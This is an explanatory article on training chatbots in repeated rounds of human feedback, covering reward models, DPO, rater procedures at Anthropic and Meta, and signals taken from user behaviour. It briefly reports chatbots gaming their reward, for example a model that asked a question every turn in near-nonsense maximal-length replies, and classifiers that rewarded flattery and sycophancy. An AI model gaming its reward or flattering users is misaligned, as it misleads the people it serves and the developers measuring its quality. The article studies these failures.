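# Training chatbots on repeated conversations with people: how the loop works and what it reinforces

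## What the training loop is and where it came from

Training on repeated conversations is a way of improving a chatbot in rounds. People talk with the current version, developers use their reactions to retrain it, and conversations with the retrained version provide the material for the next round. The people may be raters, whom a company pays to talk with the model or judge its replies, or users, who talk with a released product for their own purposes. A modern chatbot is built on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. That network can already write before the first round begins, and the loop changes what it tends to write. Because the process repeats, a slight preference among the people giving feedback can become a strong tendency in the model.

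### One round from start to finish

Suppose a rater asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the chatbot produces two replies. One recommends cold water and a little detergent. The other offers three sentences of sympathy and then recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. The rater picks the first. Developers pool that choice with thousands of others and train a second model to predict them, which can then score replies that no rater has read. They adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores, test the result, and release it if it passes. The next person to ask about a stain talks with the changed model, and developers use that person's reaction in the next round of training.

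Real systems implement these steps differently. The reaction can be a thumbs-up, a typed correction or the person's decision to keep talking. Some early systems had no score and trained on what the person had typed.

In ordinary machine learning, the model trains on a fixed dataset, and nothing it does can change that data. In the loop, the model's replies help determine the data it trains on next. People judge those replies, and the replies also shape the rest of the conversation, since a person who gets a confusing answer will write something different from a person who gets a good one.

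Developers can make use of that dependence. A model trained only on other people's smooth conversations has no examples of what follows its own mistakes. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm to address this in a task-oriented system, which keeps a running record of what the user wants. The current model talks with users, the users correct its record of their goal at every turn, and the developers add the corrected dialogues to the old ones, retrain and repeat. Because the dialogues come from the model's own behavior, the corrections address mistakes it actually makes. The drawback is that people can't give feedback on a reply the model never gives. If the chatbot never suggests white vinegar, no rater can prefer an answer that includes it, and further rounds will not help unless something makes the model vary its answers.

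### The parts and their names

The *policy* is the chat model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The model draws its replies at random according to these probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time, and training changes how likely each reply is.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the policy to imitate chosen example replies. Each example makes that reply and similar ones more likely in similar conversations. Bad replies are left out, so the policy learns nothing from them.

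A *preference pair* is two replies to the same conversation, with the better one marked. The mark doesn't show how much better that reply is, or whether either reply is good.

A *reward model*, which some papers call a preference model, is trained on human judgements to give any reply a score. It can score many more replies than raters could read, limited only by the developers' computing time.

There is a gap to bridge here, because raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

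P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two replies' scores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 69% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69%, because the prediction depends only on the gap, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another reply's score.

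During training, the rater's choice is already known, and the developers adjust the reward model so that the rule gives that choice a higher probability. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

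The rule assumes that one number per reply is enough. If half the raters love emojis and the other half hate them, the reward model's best prediction is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the reply with emojis, which is also what it would predict if no rater cared about them.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. No person reads these replies during training, so human judgement enters only through the reward model, along with any mistakes in it.

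*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how far a reply's probability has moved from the reference.

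*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy's reply probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. If the reference chooses evenly between two replies and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37; if nothing has changed, it is zero. In RLHF, developers often subtract a multiple of it from the score, so that the policy pays for straying:

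total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence

The size of the penalty depends on λ, and it can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ to 0.001. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty under a tenth of a point, and they suspected that it was unnecessary.

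### Chatbots that learned from their partners, 2016 to 2020

The loop is older than today's chatbots. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, lists it as interactive or human-in-the-loop training. According to the survey, the motive is that annotated data is limited and cannot cover every setting where a dialogue system will be used, while users are a cheap and constant source of more data.

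In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook's research lab trained a question-answering bot on a teacher's reactions. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a script that asked questions about a short story and responded to the bot's answers with praise or the correct answer. Right answers earned a numerical reward only half the time. The simplest learner imitated only those of its answers that had earned a reward. After each training run it collected a new set of reactions, and its accuracy rose from 74% in the first iteration to 98% in the sixth.

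A different learner ignored the rewards and tried to predict the teacher's words. Its accuracy over the six iterations was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Li and colleagues traced these swings to the bot's effect on its own training data. Once the bot was nearly always right, the teacher gave almost nothing but praise, so the next training set held too few corrections and the bot collapsed into making the same prediction every time. Its mistakes then brought more corrections, and it recovered before collapsing again. Balancing the kinds of feedback in the training set fixed the problem, as did making the bot answer at random half the time.

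The test with people was a single pass. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, who could see the correct answers, wrote comments on the bot's answers to 10,000 questions about films. A bot trained on 1,000 questions with known answers got 33% of new questions right, and adding the comments to its training raised that to 43%. The steady improvement over six iterations came from the test where the feedback was written by a script that made no errors in judging answers.

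Unlike film trivia, small talk mostly has no right answers. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that learned small talk from chats with paid workers. A classifier estimated from the person's latest message whether they were satisfied. If they were, that message became a new example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and trained on predicting the answer. The researchers tested how often the bot could pick, from 20 candidates, the line a person had actually said. When the bot started with 20,000 examples of people talking with each other, adding 60,000 messages classed as satisfied and 60,000 pieces of requested feedback raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with the full 131,000 examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. This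 test did not measure whether people liked the chatbot better.

Hancock and colleagues also ran two smaller comparisons. In the first, they compared collecting 40,000 pieces of requested feedback all at once with collecting half, retraining the bot, and using the retrained bot to collect the rest. Retraining midway improved the result by 0.4 points, a small but statistically significant difference. In the second, they added the bot's own lines to the examples it learned to imitate. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%, even though they kept only lines that people seemed to have liked.

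A bot can also learn from its own lines through reinforcement learning, which scores them instead of copying them. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 dialogue models on a public website and logged 14,232 exchanges. They computed a reward from signs in the text: the sentiment of the person's replies, how much the person typed, how long the conversation lasted, laughter (counted by the number of "ha"s), how closely the bot's message matched the person's, and whether the bot had asked a question. They trained new models on these logs and put them on the website, where 90 Mechanical Turk workers talked with and rated them.

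A model trained only to maximize the reward learned to ask a question every turn and make every reply the maximum length, in sentences that barely made sense. Models with a KL penalty, which kept them close to the model they had started from, stayed readable. Their summed ratings on five seven-point scales were between 14.0 and 14.7, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the models without it. All of these scores are low, and according to a footnote, the new models did better than the starting model on the signs built into the reward but not on the workers' ratings of quality. They had also become more cheerful, polite and supportive. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the logs, in which such talk had presumably drawn warm replies.

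None of these systems completed more than a couple of rounds with real people. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) ran three rounds with volunteers. Players of a free fantasy game acted out characters opposite a bot, in scenes of six turns a side, and could then play on or leave. The researchers used only the players' lines as training targets, assuming that people who enjoy the game write well even after the bot makes a mistake. Training on the bot's lines instead cut accuracy on the game's validation data from 86% to 74%. The researchers expected a better model to draw better lines from players and keep them talking longer, so each round would produce more and better data than the last.

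The first round's models had trained on dialogues by paid workers. The second round added 50,982 examples from the game, and the third added another 180,010. Accuracy at picking the player's real next line from 20 candidates rose from 81.6% in the first round to 84.6% in the second and 87.6% in the third. Players were also 1.3 percentage points (±0.7) more likely to continue to another scene when the bot had trained on game data. That effect is modest, and it doesn't show whether people also write better when they play with a better bot.

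The game also showed that the training data depends on who talks to the model. Compared with the paid workers, players used "stab" 8.5 times as often, "hug" 3.7 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and talked much less about farming. The next model learned from these conversations. Accuracy was a poor guide to what players enjoyed. The larger of two models made fewer mistakes, but players were 3.2 points less likely to keep playing after talking to it. Paid workers who marked each reply for Shuster and colleagues flagged the larger model as repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller one.

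### From small talk to assistants

Imitating the human's lines works when both sides of the conversation have the same role, as when two strangers make small talk. Hancock and colleagues left open whether it could work when the roles differ. A model that imitated people asking for help with a tax form would learn to ask for help rather than provide it. An assistant has to learn from its own replies, so it needs judgments of them, which preference pairs and reward models provide.

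Two companies have published detailed accounts of running such a loop repeatedly. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on the choices of paid workers, who talked with it and picked the better of two replies at each turn. During the last five weeks or so of data collection, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the workers the new versions to talk with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social chatbot of the same name, which plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers tune it mainly for engagement. Starting from Meta's language model Llama 3.1, they took it through 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

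## How raters converse with the model and judge its replies

Anthropic's assistant and Meta's social chatbot both learned mainly from the choices of paid raters, but the two companies organized the raters' work differently. How that work is organized determines which conversations and whose preferences the reward model learns from.

### Anthropic's procedure, turn by turn

A rater types a message, which can be a question, a task or a topic to talk about. The rater then sees two replies, which may come from the same model or from two different ones, and picks one on a scale that also records how strong the preference is. The chosen reply is added to the conversation, and the rater writes the next message. Bai and colleagues got about four comparisons from a typical conversation.

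The researchers used the strength of a rater's preference only to throw out near-ties, and counted all other comparisons equally. They told raters to click near the middle of the scale when two replies were about equally good, and especially when both had serious problems, because a firm choice between two bad replies could teach the model something bad.

Raters worked on one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that involves text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, which meant attacking the system to find its faults, they tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones.

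Each click records a judgement and also affects what the rater judges next. Suppose the rater with the wine-stained jumper picks the reply that recommends cold water. The next question will probably be about drying the jumper, and so will the next two replies. If the rater had picked the hot wash, the next message might have been a complaint about a shrunken jumper, and the rater would have judged how the assistant responds to its own bad advice. By the fourth turn, three choices between two replies could have produced eight different histories (2 × 2 × 2), and the rater judges replies in only one.

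In the helpfulness task, the conversation history contains the replies the rater liked best, so the data has few examples of recovering from a bad answer. Red-teaming conversations instead become more and more harmful. Bai and colleagues chose this red-teaming design because it let raters fully trick the model, which suited their other research on harmful behavior. They came to believe that the design had made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other developers to have raters mostly pick the reply that improves the conversation.

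The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of choices would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. But in written guidance, they asked raters to compare the assistant with a helpful friend or an expert, and warned them about invented facts, statistics and web addresses, such as an exact price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta that the assistant had no way of looking up. They also warned about friendly replies that didn't help, such as one asking to hear more about someone's pets when the person wanted advice on introducing a dog to a cat. Raters were supposed to check facts, but the researchers didn't expect much checking, and raters often preferred replies with dead links.

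The researchers also somewhat influenced the topics. In a message to their regular raters, they suggested asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, to see whether the assistant would object.

### A small workforce with a large say

Bai and colleagues began with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification, and found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. If that share held for all 162,000 comparisons, each of these workers made about 6,500 on average, or 4% of the total.

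The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, guessing that someone who writes well and raises interesting subjects will also judge replies well. They added freelancers from Upwork, a marketplace where clients can pay by the hour, which brought the core group to around 30. About half of the group came from Mechanical Turk, but that half usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards quick conversations, so the payment method also affected whose judgements made up most of the data.

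Twenty-eight members of the core group answered an anonymous survey. Twenty-three were between 25 and 44, none was 55 or older, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and 19 were white. A reward model trained on the group's choices predicts what people like them would pick. It has no information about the preferences of people unlike them, such as retired farmers, and it doesn't distinguish a widely shared preference from the habit of one very busy rater.

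When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. But it doesn't necessarily mean that either group judged badly, since two people who each pick the better reply three times out of four, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The researchers and raters could also have wanted different things from an assistant, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

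Researchers usually control quality by carefully labeling a small set of examples, mixing them into everyone's work, and correcting the raters who get them wrong. That is difficult when every rater has a different conversation. Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations, but people who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to identify. Ranking raters by agreement would have penalized some raters whose conversations were among the most useful. Frequent model updates also made comparisons over time harder. The researchers then considered judging raters by how well they reviewed other people's work, but those scores didn't match their own impressions of who wrote good conversations. They ended up collecting the data without sophisticated quality controls.

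### Judging live or from a transcript

Anthropic's training data came from raters who chatted with the model and judged its replies as they went. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used both this method, *interactive annotation*, and *static annotation*. In interactive annotation, a rater chats with a chatbot character and judges each reply as it arrives. In static annotation, the rater reads an existing conversation, from internal tests or real users, and judges only the last reply or replies. In both, the rater sees the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and the replies to judge.

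Static annotation can use conversations from the public, so raters judge the kind of chat people really have with the product, and several raters can judge exactly the same pair of replies. However, the rater has to guess what the user wanted. If someone asks a pirate character about his ship, and one reply is a quick joke while the other is a long story, only that user knows which would have been more fun. An interactive rater knows what they were hoping for and can follow up on anything odd, but they thought up the conversation as part of a paid job. Nobody else can judge it from the same position either, which was a problem for Anthropic when it asked for second opinions.

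The reward models had more trouble predicting choices made in live chats. The latest one Nie and colleagues tested, trained on data up to the end of December 2024, predicted 74.6% of choices correctly on static data and 65.0% on interactive data. On batches newer than their training data, the reward models got roughly 55 to 60% right for static annotation and 50 to 55% for interactive, which is barely better than guessing. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to how changeable live conversation is. But the two kinds of data contain different conversations, so harder topics or less consistent raters could also be responsible.

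Besides choosing between replies, Meta's raters answered set questions about quality and rewrote poor replies according to written guidelines. The questions changed as the product gained features and developed new faults, but two stayed throughout. One was whether the reply was a *false refusal*, meaning that the character had declined a reasonable request. The other was whether it was a *templated response*, meaning a phrase or pattern that recurs across replies or conversations.

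These questions catch faults that a preference pair can miss. If both replies refuse a harmless request, ranking them still produces a winner. Replies that use a stock phrase can also win many comparisons, because a rater who sees the phrase only once may find it charming.

Rewriting lets raters supply a good reply when the model hasn't produced one. Meta used it especially in a separate interactive task that tested whether characters stick to their instructions. Raters gently challenged the character. For example, they might ask a character who speaks only in riddles for a plain answer. They marked any reply that broke the character's description and wrote a suitable one if both replies failed. In the last phase of Anthropic's project, Upwork raters could similarly edit one of the two replies, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. These edits affected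 less than 10% of that phase's data.

When Nie and colleagues compared two versions of the model, raters still chose between replies at every turn, but the chat continued from a reply picked at random. If it had always continued from the preferred reply, the more popular version would have written most of the earlier replies, and the other would have had to continue a conversation in a style that wasn't its own.

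### Testing how much disagreement matters

Static annotation also let Nie and colleagues measure the effect of disagreement between raters. They took pairs of replies from user traffic, had three raters judge each pair independently, and built three training sets from the results:

- only the pairs on which all three raters agreed;
- every pair with all of its labels, including the ones that conflicted;
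- every pair with one of its three labels, picked at random, which is what a company gets if it pays for one judgement per pair.

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A *pointwise* model scores each reply separately, and the higher-scoring reply counts as better. A *pairwise* model takes both replies as input and predicts which is better. The researchers tested each model on pairs with one random label and on pairs with unanimous labels. The baseline had not trained on any of the three sets.

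| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels, with conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the single-label test, training the pointwise model appeared to bring almost no benefit, but on the unanimous test the same models beat the baseline by about four points. The choice of training set made very little difference. The set with one random label per pair did as well as the set with only agreed labels, so noisy labels were good enough for training a reward model, though not for measuring its performance.

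Suppose 70% of labels favor the reply most people would prefer, and the other 30% are random slips. The reward model trains on many similar pairs, such as a warm, specific reply against a stock phrase, and the warm reply wins 70% of them. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the penalty is smallest when the model gives the warm reply a 70% chance of winning, which takes a score gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the labels were 95% reliable, the gap would be about 2.9. The warm reply scores higher in both cases, so the noise makes the reward model less confident without changing its ranking.

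In a test, every wrong label counts against a model that gave the right answer. Even a perfect model would score only 70% here. If a model is right with probability a, and a label is right with probability q, then

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The second term covers cases where the model and the label match because both are wrong. With q at 0.7, raising the model's true accuracy from 67% to 71% raises the measured accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.4%. That 1.6-point difference is easy to lose in the random variation of a test. For a developer with a fixed budget, this suggests buying single judgements on many pairs for training and saving repeated judgements for the test set.

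The same averaging may explain why Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned these preferences only from raters. A careless click can lower one rater's agreement rate, but it has little effect on a model trained on many thousands of clicks.

I would not lean too hard on the 71%, however, because pairs that get a unanimous verdict are probably the easy ones.

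Even the baseline scored eight points higher on the unanimous test than on the single-label test. The unanimous test leaves out pairs on which raters' tastes differ, where there may be no right answer. Averaging labels also removes only the errors that raters make independently. If most raters lean towards longer replies, extra labels will reinforce that tendency in the reward model.

Nie and colleagues add that their experiment was about engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that work requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among raters. They applied a stricter standard to the feature that lets Meta's characters send images without being asked, keeping only examples where several raters largely agreed that the moment suited an image and that the image's written description fitted the conversation.

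### What people still judge

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. Developers have since automated some of the judging in those areas. They can check some tasks automatically, such as by running a program to see whether it passes its tests. For others, a language model can grade the replies, often with a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for the wine stain might give points for recommending cold water and deduct them for recommending heat.

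Meta already combined these methods for its chatbot. Raters' preferences supplied the main reward, while simple scripts counted emojis and measured length, and a language model checked for preachy replies and false refusals. To measure how often characters broke their instructions, staff and outside experts held mildly adversarial chats with them, and a language model counted the violations.

The Chinese developer Z.ai has described a similar mixture for its GLM models. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists rule-based feedback, feedback from AI models, and a reward model trained on human preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) explains why its developers combined several kinds of reward. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but the model being trained can more easily learn superficial tricks that raise its score. Generative reward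 models, which are language models that write an evaluation, are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The GLM-5 developers also had people write expert replies for the model to use as examples of style, because they had noticed that training only on model-written replies tends to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese company, describes a larger change. For tasks without an easily checked answer, the developers dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single score. Instead, the model being trained grades replies using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. The developers say this gives robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations. But the model may miss the same faults when grading that it misses when writing.

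DeepSeek still used people to compare finished models on open-ended office work, because automated measures often miss what makes such work good. The test had 30 professional tasks in Chinese from 13 industries. Raters didn't know which model had produced which answer. They judged whether each answer completed the task and followed instructions, and how good its content and formatting were. DeepSeek's model won or tied 63% of the comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People also wrote the scoring rubrics for the company's internal coding test.

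Human preferences can help produce rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a way to train a model to write a new rubric for each research question. People first choose between two reports on the same question. The rubric writer then earns a reward if its rubric scores the chosen report higher. It loses points for bad formatting, and an AI judge also rates the rubric's quality, but only the human choices tie the rubric to what readers prefer. These choices influence the model that writes the reports indirectly, through the rubrics.

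*Rubricon* (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, with rewards based on automatically generated rubrics. One copy learned from Rubricon's own rubrics and the other from those of a competing method. Both were tested on HealthBench, a set of health-related conversations, using rubrics written by experts. The copy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. The same AI grader applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so some of the improvement over the course of training may come from learning what that grader accepts.

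Anthropic still uses raters for much of what they did in 2022. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on that model's training and testing, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work that people do through outside platforms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies. However, AI has taken over some of the grading. In the safety tests described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, which include long conversations and ambiguous requests, Anthropic's own models grade Claude's replies, and people review the grades for accuracy.

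## What users' behaviour tells the trainer

Paid raters are hired to compare two replies, while a user normally sees one reply and then taps thumbs up or down, sends another message, copies the answer or closes the app. A product with millions of users produces far more of these reactions than a company could buy from raters, and they come from people with real problems to solve. But nobody asked these people to judge the reply, so developers have to guess what each reaction means.

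### Three kinds of signal and their other causes

Some *user signals* are explicit feedback: thumbs up or down, emoji reactions and written comments. Others are behavioral, such as continuing the chat, leaving, regenerating a reply (asking the model to try again) or editing what the model wrote. Others are verbal and come in the user's next message, which may correct the model, complain or say thanks.

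| Signal | What the log records | Usual label | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | A tap on one reply | Good reply | Politeness at the end of a chat, or pleasure at an earlier reply |
| Thumbs-down | A tap on one reply | Bad reply | Annoyance with a slow app, or with a refusal that was right |
| Written comment | Text about one reply | Reply needs work | A complaint about the product as a whole |
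| Continuing | A new message within a set time | Good reply | The reply was wrong and the user is objecting |
| Regenerating | A request for another version | Bad reply | Curiosity about what else the model would write |
| Leaving | No further message | Bad reply, in a social chatbot | The user got what they needed |
| Editing | The user's final version of the text | Final version is better | The user changed their mind about the task |
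| Correction | The text of the next message | Bad reply, with a hint for fixing it | The user is mistaken, or wants something new |
| Thanks | The text of the next message | Good reply | Habit or sarcasm |

These labels can contradict each other. Someone who reads the advice to hot-wash a wool jumper and replies "that will shrink it!" has complained, but has also continued the conversation. Most of these signals also don't compare two answers, as a preference pair does. A thumbs-up on an answer recommending cold water doesn't show whether the user would have preferred one about white vinegar.

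Users' behaviour is easier to interpret when they have to complete the task themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at the Chinese company Tencent that learns from what programmers end up writing. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. While both blocks stay in the file and the programmer works between them, the system treats the gap as unfinished. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes either block, the system takes whatever now fills the gap as the right answer. A language model trims that answer to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and the system trains the completion model to produce that piece from the original context.

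The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of that rise could come from trimming the suggestions so that programmers could check them in seconds, since shorter suggestions are easier to accept. Even so, a programmer's final code is more informative than a thumbs-down because it includes an answer as well as a judgement. Chat rarely produces such evidence, because a person who gets bad laundry advice has no reason to write out a better version.

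### Meta's signal classifiers

Nie and colleagues tested five signals from users of Meta's characters: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user continued the conversation within 10 minutes of the reply. As with raters' choices, they trained classifiers to predict these signals so that new replies could be scored. Each classifier takes the character's instructions, the conversation so far and a reply, and estimates the probability that a particular signal will follow.

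The training target is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it didn't. The penalty for a wrong prediction works as it does for the reward model, but the labels are much less clear. For thumbs-up, a 0 can mean that the user disliked the reply or that they never rate replies.

The 10-minute rule has a similar problem. A user who is enjoying a pirate story but gets off a bus and returns after 15 minutes counts as not continuing, while one who immediately asks the pirate to stop repeating himself counts as continuing. The rule suits Meta's product better than it would suit an assistant, because Meta wants people to keep chatting, whereas someone who asks an assistant how to clean a jumper can reasonably leave once they have the answer.

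Nie and colleagues found four biases in these signals.

Users often give feedback late. If a chatbot asks whether a jumper is wool or cotton before giving instructions, the user will probably just answer, then give a thumbs-up to the full instructions. The question gets no rating, even though the instructions depended on it. A classifier trained on such logs favors long answers over clarifying questions.

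Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots thank each other and say good night. The classifier therefore learns to reward pleasantries and flattery, a problem that Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative feedback differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 6% of replies in image chats and 2% in romantic ones. A classifier that predicts 6% for every image reply and 2% for every romantic reply will be right on average but useless for telling a good romantic reply from a bad one.

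Earlier turns can also hide the quality of the latest reply. A user who has enjoyed ten turns with the pirate will probably keep going after one dull line. The classifier reads the whole conversation, so it can use the user's good mood to predict that they will continue, and give little weight to the dull line.

Meta kept only the classifiers for continuing and thumbs-up, which Nie and colleagues found the most consistent and reliable. In a small study, both agreed closely with the reward model trained on raters' choices. This is some reassurance that they measure quality, but it also suggests that they added little to the raters' choices. Their scores also trended upward through version 12, which then failed with real users, so rising scores didn't guarantee a better chatbot.

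The researchers used these two classifiers to select training data, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. In *rejection sampling*, a model writes several replies to the same conversation, and developers keep the highest-scoring one as an example to imitate. The researchers used the classifiers' scores alongside the reward model's to rank the replies.

Some of the classifier's biases matter less when it is used only to choose among candidate replies. The candidates all belong to the same conversation, so the topic and the user's earlier mood affect their scores about equally and hardly change which one is chosen. A preference for long answers or warm farewells does affect the ranking, because it concerns the reply itself, but selection can only choose from what an existing model has already written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the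 score, so it can turn a small bias in the classifier into a large one in the chatbot. Nie and colleagues consider it an open research problem to make user signals work as a direct reward.

### Learning from the next message

A follow-up message can show what was wrong with a reply and how to fix it. The simplest way to use one is to look for certain words. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, subtract a point when the next message contains a term such as "incorrect" or "redo", and add up to a point for "thanks" or "continue". If the user has changed the subject, the score counts for less. People also type "continue" when an answer has stopped halfway, so the word doesn't always signal approval.

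The system uses the score to decide which of a user's stored preferences to show the chat model, which it doesn't retrain. When a user is unhappy, the system attributes the problem mostly to retrieval if it had retrieved no relevant preference, and otherwise mostly to something else, perhaps bad arithmetic in the reply. Without this step, the stored profiles drifted badly. In the tests, a language model played the users.

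In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which uses the content of users' messages instead of reducing it to a score. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% tried the same task again with some feedback, just under 5% tried again without any, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Jin and colleagues say praise is rare because satisfied users often just leave, which Meta's continuation signal counts against a reply.

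The 26.5% may be too high. For the sorting, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o two of the user's messages without the reply between them. In one example they count as feedback, a user asks what it means to wear a hood in a fictional world, and then how different social classes there see it. They take the second question as a sign of what the first answer should have covered. But a user who liked the first answer could equally have asked it, in which case training would penalize a good reply.

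In *user-guided rewrites*, the method for messages classed as feedback, the model revises its earlier reply based on the user's follow-up. The original and the revision then form a preference pair, with the revision marked as preferred.

Here is how that works with a real exchange from WildChat. A user asked for a 2,000-word essay on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking. ChatGPT's essay ran to about 9,400 characters, or roughly 1,500 words. The user answered, "i said 2000 + word". From this, the method builds a training example with three parts:

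- the conversation, which ends with the original request for a 2,000-word essay;
- the rejected reply, which is the essay that fell short;
- the preferred reply, which is a longer essay that the model writes after reading the complaint.

The conversation that the model trains on leaves out the user's complaint. DPO raises the probability of the longer essay relative to the shorter one, given only the original request, so the model should learn to reach the requested length without a reminder. If the longer essay also has more headings, the model may learn to add headings too, even though the user never mentioned them.

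In the actual experiment, unlike in this example, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama. They were training a small Llama model and didn't want it to learn from ChatGPT's writing. The users had been complaining about ChatGPT's replies, so a complaint about a short essay could end up attached to a Llama essay that was long enough.

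Many requests have no useful follow-up. For these, the researchers used *persona-based rewards*. A language model reads a user's past messages and writes a persona, which is a list of up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. The chat model then writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them with the persona as an additional input. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the preference pair. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 50% wanted expansive answers and 36% wanted concise ones.

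To test the new model, Jin and colleagues held out recent conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier chats and judged whether that user would prefer the new model's reply or ChatGPT's original one. The second column gives the results when the chat model also had a persona in its instructions.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT | With a persona in the instructions |
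|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% | 52.5% |

Without a persona in the instructions, rewrites guided by the user's feedback gained 19.5 points, and rewrites that ignored it gained 13.8. The feedback therefore accounts for 5.7 points, which is still a useful improvement. In a separate study, ten people each judged 50 replies and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

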